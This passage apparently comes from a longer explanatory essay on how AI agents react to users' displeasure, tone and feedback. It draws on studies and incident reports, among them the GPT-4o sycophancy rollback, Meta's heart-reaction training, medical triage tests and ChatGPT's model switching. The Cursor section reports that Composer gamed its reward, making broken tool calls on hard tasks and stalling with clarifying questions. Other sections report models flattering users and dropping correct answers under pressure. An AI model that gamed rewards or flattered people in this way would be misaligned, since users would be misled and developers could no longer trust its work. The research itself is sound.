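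It is harder to say whether agents in everyday use ask often enough. *Beyond Oracle Communication* also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which two automated judges agreed, 23.7% had some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asks a question in about 3% of turns. Even at that rate, a session with 20 turns would have a 46% chance of containing at least one question if questions came at random. Whether the questions come in the sessions that need them matters more, and an agent that asks mainly to avoid blame will ask many of its questions where they aren't needed.

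### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all these results depend on language models playing the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely such simulated users resemble people. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the people in how it behaved, how it rated the agent and how often the agent succeeded. The best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

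The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, where a person might have objected. They also rated the agent more generously than people did. They differed most from people in communication style, which includes politeness and wordiness. On this measure, groups of people scored 87 out of 100 for similarity to one another, while DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall, scored 45. Implicit cues such as hedges and curt replies are part of communication style, the area where simulated users are least realistic.

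*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that results also depend on which model plays the user. In 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A more tightly controlled simulator may reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to decide what the user does next, and a language model only to interpret the agent's replies and write the user's messages. When they replaced that language model with another on 100 scenarios, no agent's pass rate changed by more than 4%.

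Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, chosen so that the agent had succeeded half the time with simulated customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation therefore predicted the first group's success rate almost exactly, but a developer who relied on it would have missed the 11-point gap between the groups.

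The match between simulated and real users was also worse on individual tasks than on average. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Some of that difference is probably chance, since an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants.

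People playing a part are also an imperfect standard. Participants in both studies followed written instructions about what to want, whereas a customer trying to get their own money back might be less patient and give more hints. Because the instructions fixed the goal in advance, neither study shows how people behave when they change their minds halfway through their own task.

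## GPT-4o and Cursor: models trained on users' reactions

The simulated users in those tests are more cooperative than real people, who react to chatbots and coding agents all day. Developers can train models on those reactions, which sets in advance how strongly the model responds when any user is pleased or displeased. An agent that misreads one curt reply gives one user the wrong report, but a model trained to do whatever pleases people may learn to please every user, even when they are mistaken.

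### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

To train such a model, OpenAI starts with one that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

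The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w for the honest reply and 0.7 + 0.9w for the flattering one. The flattering reply has the higher total once w exceeds 0.25, even though the primary signal favours the honest reply as much as before.

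Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, but like implicit feedback they favour replies that please the user. Someone who rates a reply straight after reading it is going by first impressions, often before they could find out whether the reply was any good. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The GPT-4o update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

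OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but they missed the problem because none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the same kind of reaction had helped train the model. A model that had become too eager to please would therefore be expected to do well.

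Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of positive signals from users. It later described this as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

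OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when a bad answer causes trouble the user notices later, but less so if the user never connects the trouble with the answer.

### Heart reactions and goodbyes

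An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of rewarding a chatbot for users' approval better than OpenAI's account does. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to heart reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

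| | Hearts not rewarded | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms: roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Helpfulness fell even though its weight in training stayed the same.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart when they are ending a conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart. The most heavily trained version said goodbye the most, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't asked to leave. Han and colleagues also found that the model predicting hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so they expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone.

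Both versions trained on heart reactions ended about half as many replies with a question. Many of the missing questions were probably ones like "How can I help you further?", which users don't need. But agents also end replies with questions that keep them from writing the wrong report, and users rarely give those a heart.

### Two unwanted lessons at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on the responses of its users. Cursor collects their interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for obvious regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

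Cursor tracks whether an agent's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. The post doesn't give the starting rates. If the changes are relative and one message in ten had been a dissatisfied follow-up, the drop would be about three messages in a thousand.

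An edit that stays in the code is a better sign than a heart, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. But an edit can also stay because nobody has looked at it. A fall in complaints is harder to interpret, because users who give up don't complain and automatic detectors of dissatisfaction make many mistakes.

Training also taught Composer two things Cursor didn't want. One involved the tools that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, with these consequences:

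1. On a hard task, Composer usually failed, and the failure earned a negative reward.
2. Training therefore made genuine attempts at such tasks less likely.
3. If Composer made a broken tool call instead, Cursor discarded the example, so no negative reward followed.
4. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer came to make broken calls.

Suppose a success is worth +1, a failure is worth −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and counts as 0, so the broken call scores higher. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then be worth −1, making a genuine attempt the better choice. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce this pattern without the model planning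 it.

The other unwanted behavior Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could earn a penalty, but a question couldn't because it contained no code. On the same scale, an edit with a 40% chance of being right would be worth −0.2 on average, while a question would be worth 0.

Cursor wanted some of this, because a good agent asks when a request is ambiguous. But under Horvitz's rule, an agent stops asking and acts once it is sure enough, and Cursor's reward function apparently had nothing that worked this way. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had left the reward function alone. They noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the function until the rate was stable, though they don't give the new formula.

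Rewarding heart reactions led one model to ask fewer questions, while rewarding good edits led another to ask more. Neither change had much to do with which questions users needed to be asked. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor guide to how unsure it is, unless one knows what its developer rewarded.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch with real users. A simulation just gives a cheating model a higher score, but real users who are trying to get something done will object, so each attempt becomes "a bug report". This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the work undone. It is less plausible for flattery, because the GPT-4o users in the A/B test seemed to like the model that OpenAI had to withdraw.

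### What displeasure is evidence of

An agent can respond to displeasure without becoming a sycophant if it separates what the user wants from what is true. Users usually know best how long they want a report to be, but being upset about last quarter's revenue doesn't make them an authority on what it was.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the user would have reacted in the same way if the agent had been right. Suppose the report says that revenue fell by 4%, and the user replies, "That's awful, it can't be right." Let F be the event that the figure is wrong and D the user's reaction. Assume that 2% of such figures are wrong, and that users react like this to 90% of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones, since a fall in revenue is unwelcome either way. Then

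P(F | D) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03.

The reaction has raised the probability of an error from 2% to 3%. Checking the figure may still be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and a wrong figure in front of the board would be embarrassing. But if the check confirms the figure, the agent should keep it.

The complaint "There are far too many tables" is different because it concerns the user's own wishes. The agent can take it as strong evidence of what the user wants without first deciding whether the user is correct.

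The situation is very different when the user gives a reason. If the user writes, "That can't be right, the Lisbon invoice came in after you pulled the data", the agent has learned something about revenue, and would have learned the same thing from a cheerful message. Even without a reason, a finance director's doubt about a figure can be stronger evidence than a stranger's, because the director may have noticed something without explaining it.

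Some messages raise both questions at once. A user who dislikes the paragraph about losses may want it shorter, gentler or removed. The agent can shorten it and soften the wording, but it shouldn't leave the losses out. A thumbs-down looks the same whether the reply was too long or contained an unwelcome truth, so training on these ratings alone can discourage unwelcome truths as well as long replies.

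### Giving up correct answers

Models do treat a user's doubt as evidence about facts, even when the user gives no reason for it. In an earlier experiment called FlipFlop, Laban and colleagues followed a model's answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" and found that models often changed their answers and became less accurate overall. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, ran a similar test on four newer models with 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, and added a blunter challenge, "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers when challenged while others kept them, and their accuracy before the challenge didn't explain this wide difference.

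*Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, challenges with no new information made models abandon correct answers without leading them to fix wrong ones. This gives little support to the argument that wavering is defensible because doubt prompts a model to check its work.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a case in which Claude 4.5 correctly picked Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after the user wrote that most people disagreed, citing the consensus the user had mentioned. This single example was chosen to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

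Many cases are less dramatic. A model may keep its answer but soften it, as an employee might tell a hopeful boss that a doomed deal "might not work out". Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured this kind of partial deference in 18 models. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, such as the effect of social media on teenagers' anxiety, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim but trying not to give the model any new evidence. Language models then estimated v, the probability that the user seemed to assign to the claim, and c, the probability that the reply conveyed. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

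logit(c) = α + β · logit(v),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The score is 100 times the average β. A score of 0 means that the reply doesn't depend on what the user seems to believe, and a score of 100 would mean that it moves as far as the user does.

They calculated one score for conversations, in which the user wants an answer, and another for instructions, in which the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. The table gives scores for leading models in August 2026.

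| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 would treat a claim as 50% likely with a neutral user. With a user who seems 90% sure, its reply would convey about 65% in conversation and 82% during a task. For Claude Fable 5, the figures would be about 50% in conversation and 60% during a task.

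All 18 models deferred more when they had a task to do, which matters for agents because most of the messages they receive are instructions. Going along with an instruction is often right. For example, someone who wants talking points for a debate doesn't need to hear the other side. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only prompts where the truth clearly mattered, such as a doctor asking for a report to support discharging a patient, based on a doubtful reading of the symptoms. In one test, a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 made the sign with the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected the number and still made the sign.

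The exact scores are uncertain. One of the two judging models gave instruction scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other, but the ranking of the models being judged hardly changed.

It also isn't enough for a model to disagree if the user can't tell. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that some models contradict users' false claims, but often indirectly and with mixed signals, and that their replies did little to correct people's misconceptions. The models were more ambiguous when the prompt carried more authority. First officers also tended to hint when they corrected a captain, and users can miss an agent's hints just as easily.

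### Sad users and warm models

A user who is upset may get worse answers even without disputing anything, though the effect seems small for ordinary models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The three models they tested usually answered about as accurately as before, and stronger emotional wording made only a modest difference. The effects varied more in questions about social situations, where feelings are more likely to matter to the answer.

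Training a model to be warm makes a larger difference. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to preserve their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with checkable answers, including medical ones. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than those of the original models.

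| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees with them, while the original model explains that the Earth is a sphere.

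Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness made no significant difference to it. These results suggest that an agent is at least as likely to make a comforting mistake with a sad user as with an angry one, though its designers might worry most about angry users because they press hardest.

Further training of any kind might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. These cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability. The warm style, or something that came with it, is therefore the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors.

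A developer can ask for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tried this with two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper. The loss of accuracy was usually smaller and less consistent than with training, but one model's error rate still rose by up to 14 points with users who held false beliefs.

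The five models are old now, and the researchers trained them to be warm without also rewarding accuracy. A company that trained for both might avoid much of the loss of accuracy, so the study doesn't prove that a kind agent must be unreliable. It does show that a developer can't assume a change of tone leaves accuracy unchanged, which is a problem for the idea that adjusting manner is nearly harmless. Shorter messages still look safe, but it would be wise to test a sympathetic style for accuracy before using it.

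### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots agree with users about their conduct rather than about facts. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The forum's verdicts are opinions rather than facts, and some may be unfair, but models that sided with about half of these writers were probably too generous.

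The researchers tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or a more critical one. Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers measured these intentions straight after the chat, so some people may have apologised later anyway.

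The participants nevertheless thought the agreeable replies were better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the difference in rated quality was 9%, and the agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel. If a company trains on ratings like these, it will reward the replies that left people less willing to make amends, and the ratings will improve.

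One of the experiments separated friendliness from agreement by giving some people a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the reply took their side affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but its style made no significant difference. A reply can therefore offer sympathy without endorsement, though training a model to be sympathetic may also make it more likely to endorse what users say.

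A user doesn't have to be vain or careless for agreement to mislead them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works through the case of a perfectly rational one. The user has a hypothesis h and some evidence d₀, and asks the AI for another piece of evidence, d₁. The user then updates in the usual way:

p(h | d₁, d₀) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀).

This is correct if d₁ is a fair sample of the world. But a sycophantic AI picks d₁ to fit the hypothesis the user already favours. The user doesn't know this and counts d₁ as independent support, so their confidence grows with each exchange while they get no closer to the truth. For example, if a manager suspects that a fall in revenue is seasonal, an agent that keeps finding examples of seasonal falls will make the manager more confident, even if every example is accurate.

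### Measuring how far an answer should move

To call a change of answer sycophantic, one needs some idea of how far the answer should have moved. A user's opinion can be real evidence, so a shift towards it isn't automatically a fault. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use a model's own estimates as the standard. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing E:

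P*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | ¬X) · P(¬X)].

Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 40% chance of ending in a deal. It also estimates that a friendly opening is 60% likely if there will be a deal and 30% likely if there won't. After a friendly opening, it should put the chance of a deal at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%. If it answers 57% to a neutral question but 75% when the user says they expect a deal, the extra 18 points come from the user's opinion.

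The user's opinion might be informative, so Atwell and colleagues add a comparison in which an unknown third person holds the same view. In all six models they compared, the user's view moved the estimate further than the third person's. The difference was enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 50% to about 76% for a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters.

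The method doesn't need a known right answer, so it also works for moral questions and predictions. Its weakness is that it compares the user's view with a stranger's, and a user who is taking part in a negotiation may know more about it than a stranger does. Giving the user's view extra weight would then be reasonable. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by asking about other people's conversations and general social norms, but an agent's users often know more than a stranger about the work they have assigned.

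Atwell and colleagues also separated cases where a model reacted too strongly to evidence from those where it reacted too weakly. Deferring to the user generally made overreactions worse, but it usually brought a model that had underreacted closer to the rational answer. The researchers regard this improvement as luck, since the model moved for a bad reason, but it does show that a model can also be wrong by not changing its answer.

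### Ignoring the user is also an error

The easiest way to stop a model from deferring to users is to make it stubborn. Botas and colleagues point out that a model with rigid beliefs could do well on their test while ignoring good evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) show in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that current models do this to some extent.

The researchers gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a statement supporting an answer the model wouldn't otherwise have chosen. The statement came either from the user or from a source the prompt described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the statement supported the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the reliable source's answer 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 resisted good corrections as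 well as bad suggestions. It looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 because it adopted the user's answer only 21% of the time, but it adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time.

Instructions against sycophancy had a similar effect. When the researchers told models not to defer to the user, without mentioning other sources, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models deferred less and kept most of their other abilities, but also accepted fewer reliable corrections.

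Shapira and colleagues conclude that deferring to a user's false claim is mostly an excessive form of a useful behavior, changing an answer in response to new information. In support, they found that models deferred about as much when told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. This counts against the idea that the model tailors each answer to please its reader. It doesn't rule out that training on people's approval created the habit, since the habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

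The trade-off may not apply to every kind of sycophancy. The researchers found no consistent sign that flattery, or excessive approval of users' personal choices, depends on the same weights. A developer might therefore be able to reduce praise without making a model ignore corrections. They recommend testing any remedy by measuring both how often the model gives in to unsupported claims and how often it still accepts well-supported ones.

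A test of this kind could give the agent writing the quarterly report two versions of the same complaint. In one, the user says only that the revenue figure is wrong, but the accounts confirm the figure, so the agent should keep it. In the other, the user adds that the Lisbon invoice is missing, and the accounts confirm this, so the agent should correct the figure. An agent that changes the figure both times is sycophantic, and one that keeps it both times will send the board a wrong number.

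## When tone changed the response: medical triage tests and ChatGPT's model switching

An agent has reason to change a revenue figure if a user complains that an invoice is missing, but not because the complaint has an exclamation mark. Researchers can test whether a model makes this distinction by rewriting a message without changing its facts. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) did this with patients' medical questions in *The Medium is the Message* and found that models often changed their advice.

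### The same rash in different words

The researchers started with about 200 questions. Some came from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, and the rest came from cancer patients invented by GPT-4. They left out questions about conditions for which the patient's sex matters and made nine altered copies of each remaining question. Five copies differed from the original only in typing or punctuation. For the other four, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges, or added emotional language.

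One patient asks whether a rash on the arms and legs is a side effect of cancer treatment. The hedged and emotional versions of the message describe the same rash in different tones. The hedged version uses "I think" and "perhaps". The emotional version, which the researchers call "colorful", opens with "Oh god" and replaces a full stop with an exclamation mark.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered every version. The smaller Llama 3 model then recorded whether each answer, including its own, told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. Models can answer the same message differently by chance, so the researchers also repeated the original questions and subtracted the changes this produced. The table shows the remaining changes in advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

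| Change to the message | Advice changed | Moved towards self-care | Wrongly moved towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedging | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing mistakes | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only cases where the researchers had a doctor's answer, which may be why its figure for typing mistakes is higher than the previous column's. Across all nine changes, the paper gives averages of 7.3 points for changed advice, 4.6 for moves towards self-care and 4.1 for wrong moves. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates the result when it describes a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, because the larger figure counts changes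 in either direction.

The models' overall accuracy on these questions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the extra patients wrongly told to stay at home. In a separate test where models diagnosed simulated patients, accuracy fell by about 7 points.

After most of the alterations, models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women they didn't need to go. When the message contained extra spaces, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The researchers also removed the patient's gender from messages and asked each model to guess it. They found similar gaps between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men.

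### Over-reading without an emotion detector

A model that sends a patient home because they wrote "oh god" is in effect over-reading the message, though nobody designed it to judge patients' moods. A language model computes its reply from the whole message, including the spelling and exclamation marks. If excited messages in its training data tended to get reassurance while sober ones got referrals, the model could reproduce that pattern. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

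It also doesn't fit every row of the table. Extra spaces express no feeling, yet they changed the advice about as often as typing mistakes did. Some of the effect is therefore probably instability, where any unusual feature of a message can change a close decision, though the patient gets different advice either way.

So a developer can't prevent over-reading just by leaving out an emotion detector. An agent writing the quarterly report might produce a thinner analysis for a user who types carelessly, and neither the user nor the developer would notice. The hedging result is also worrying because callers to British doctors often softened their requests even when they were seriously ill. A model that treats hesitant wording as a sign of a mild problem will fail some of the people who most need care.

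### Whether doctors do the same

Doctors might also be swayed by tone, so a fair judgment of the models requires comparing them with people. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of medical cases. The students' decisions on the original and altered versions of a case were more closely related than the models' were.

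That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the models' low scores may partly reflect how rarely they recommended managing at home. The researchers used mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. Someone who nearly always gives the same answer gets a low score even if they never change their mind. A perfectly consistent model that recommends managing at home to 2% of patients can score at most 0.14 bits, while a student who recommends it to 40% could score up to 0.97.

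*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, avoids this difficulty by measuring accuracy. It recruited ten physicians and, for each original case, took the majority view of three of them as the correct answer. GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. Emotional language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B never lost more than 3.6 points, but it was the least accurate model to begin with.

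The rewriting may occasionally have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of alteration, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Selecting cases this way almost guaranteed that the physicians' accuracy would barely change, as happened, but it can't explain the models' losses.

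In this study, the models tended to recommend too much care, and often recommended even more after the alterations. In the earlier study, the alterations moved them towards recommending too little. Tone therefore doesn't reliably push models in either direction. In their first paper, Gourabathina and colleagues had already described the results as brittleness and warned against expecting any particular change to recur. The models in all three studies are old, and current ones may be more consistent.

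Ignoring tone wouldn't be ideal either, because an anxious patient may exaggerate a symptom that a dismissive one would play down. A doctor who recognises that a patient is anxious can allow for the anxious tone and still take the symptoms seriously. *BayesBench* (2026) tests whether models can make a similar adjustment. A simulated patient describes symptoms in a particular style, one message at a time, and the model rates the urgency on a four-level scale. Models could often identify the style but didn't reliably use it to adjust their ratings.

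### Guessing who the user is

The way people write also gives clues to their age, education and background. For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were known. They ended each conversation with the same questions, whose right answers didn't depend on who was asking, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor or what starting salary the user should get.

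Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to slightly under half of the medical questions. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both more likely to recommend medical attention to most non-White groups than to White users, and less likely to recommend it to older people. The salary differences were small, a little over $400 at most.

These results exaggerate how often identity matters in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The results also don't establish that writing style was responsible, since some users may have stated their age or ethnicity, and different groups may have discussed different topics. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models inferred users' gender and race from stereotypical topics. For some groups, models kept to that guess even after users said they belonged to a different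 group, which is harder to excuse than guessing when users have said nothing.

Newer models show a milder version of the problem. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in many forms, in English and Chinese. Some versions used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked the same thing in plainer, looser language. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered all of them, and a check of 230 answers found no factual errors. But when the wording made the user seem to know less about medicine, the answers were less complete and had fewer practical next steps. On a five-point scale of missing substance, the gap in English was consistent but small, between 0.08 and 0.15.

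The gap also appears outside medicine. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models writing tasks worded in English of varying fluency. The models mirrored users' weaker vocabulary and organisation, though not their spelling mistakes, and gave noticeably worse answers to the least fluent prompts. Someone who asks for help because they find English difficult may therefore get less help.

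Shorter or simpler wording can help such a user, but it becomes a problem when the model also drops content. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes removing irrelevant clues to identity from the question, answering the neutral version, and then adapting the style. Xu and colleagues tried telling models to keep the medical content the same for everyone while adjusting the wording. The instruction alone solved little of the problem, reducing the missing content by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

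### Why ChatGPT began switching models

The models in these experiments responded to tone without anyone intending it, but OpenAI made ChatGPT do so deliberately. ChatGPT has a router, a program that chooses which model will answer. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. The router would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected".

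OpenAI switched models because reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to persuade to break them. Without the switch, users could stay with GPT-4o, whose April update had flattered people and fuelled their anger.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the router then began sending distressed users of non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply more quickly.

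### Users who hadn't asked to be switched

By late September, users had noticed the switching. The Decoder reported on one user's technical analysis, which found that the router often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages, and even questions about the chatbot's persona. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". That covers far more than acute distress, including emotional conversations about a funeral or a new baby in which the person is in no danger.

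Paying subscribers were especially annoyed, because they had chosen a model and ChatGPT gave them no way to turn the switching off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one complaint: "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow." Turley replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that switching was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

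That reply helps only users who already suspect a switch. Someone who gets an unusually stiff answer may think they phrased the question badly, or that the model has got worse. Users can't object to a switch they don't know about, just as they can't object when an agent silently replaces a report with a summary, although the switch doesn't change the task's goal. One subscriber also disputed that the switch was temporary, complaining in the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* that their conversations stayed on the other model whatever they talked about.

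The complaints resurfaced when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments, and most of the replies were sharply critical. Users said that complaining about work or describing a fight in Dungeons & Dragons could make ChatGPT switch models. Some neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts found the sudden changes hard to cope with. OpenAI answered that it had "a lot of feedback to work on". People who join these discussions are unusually engaged, so we can't tell from the thread how many ChatGPT users minded, but it does show that a false alarm can matter to the person it affects.

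### What OpenAI measured

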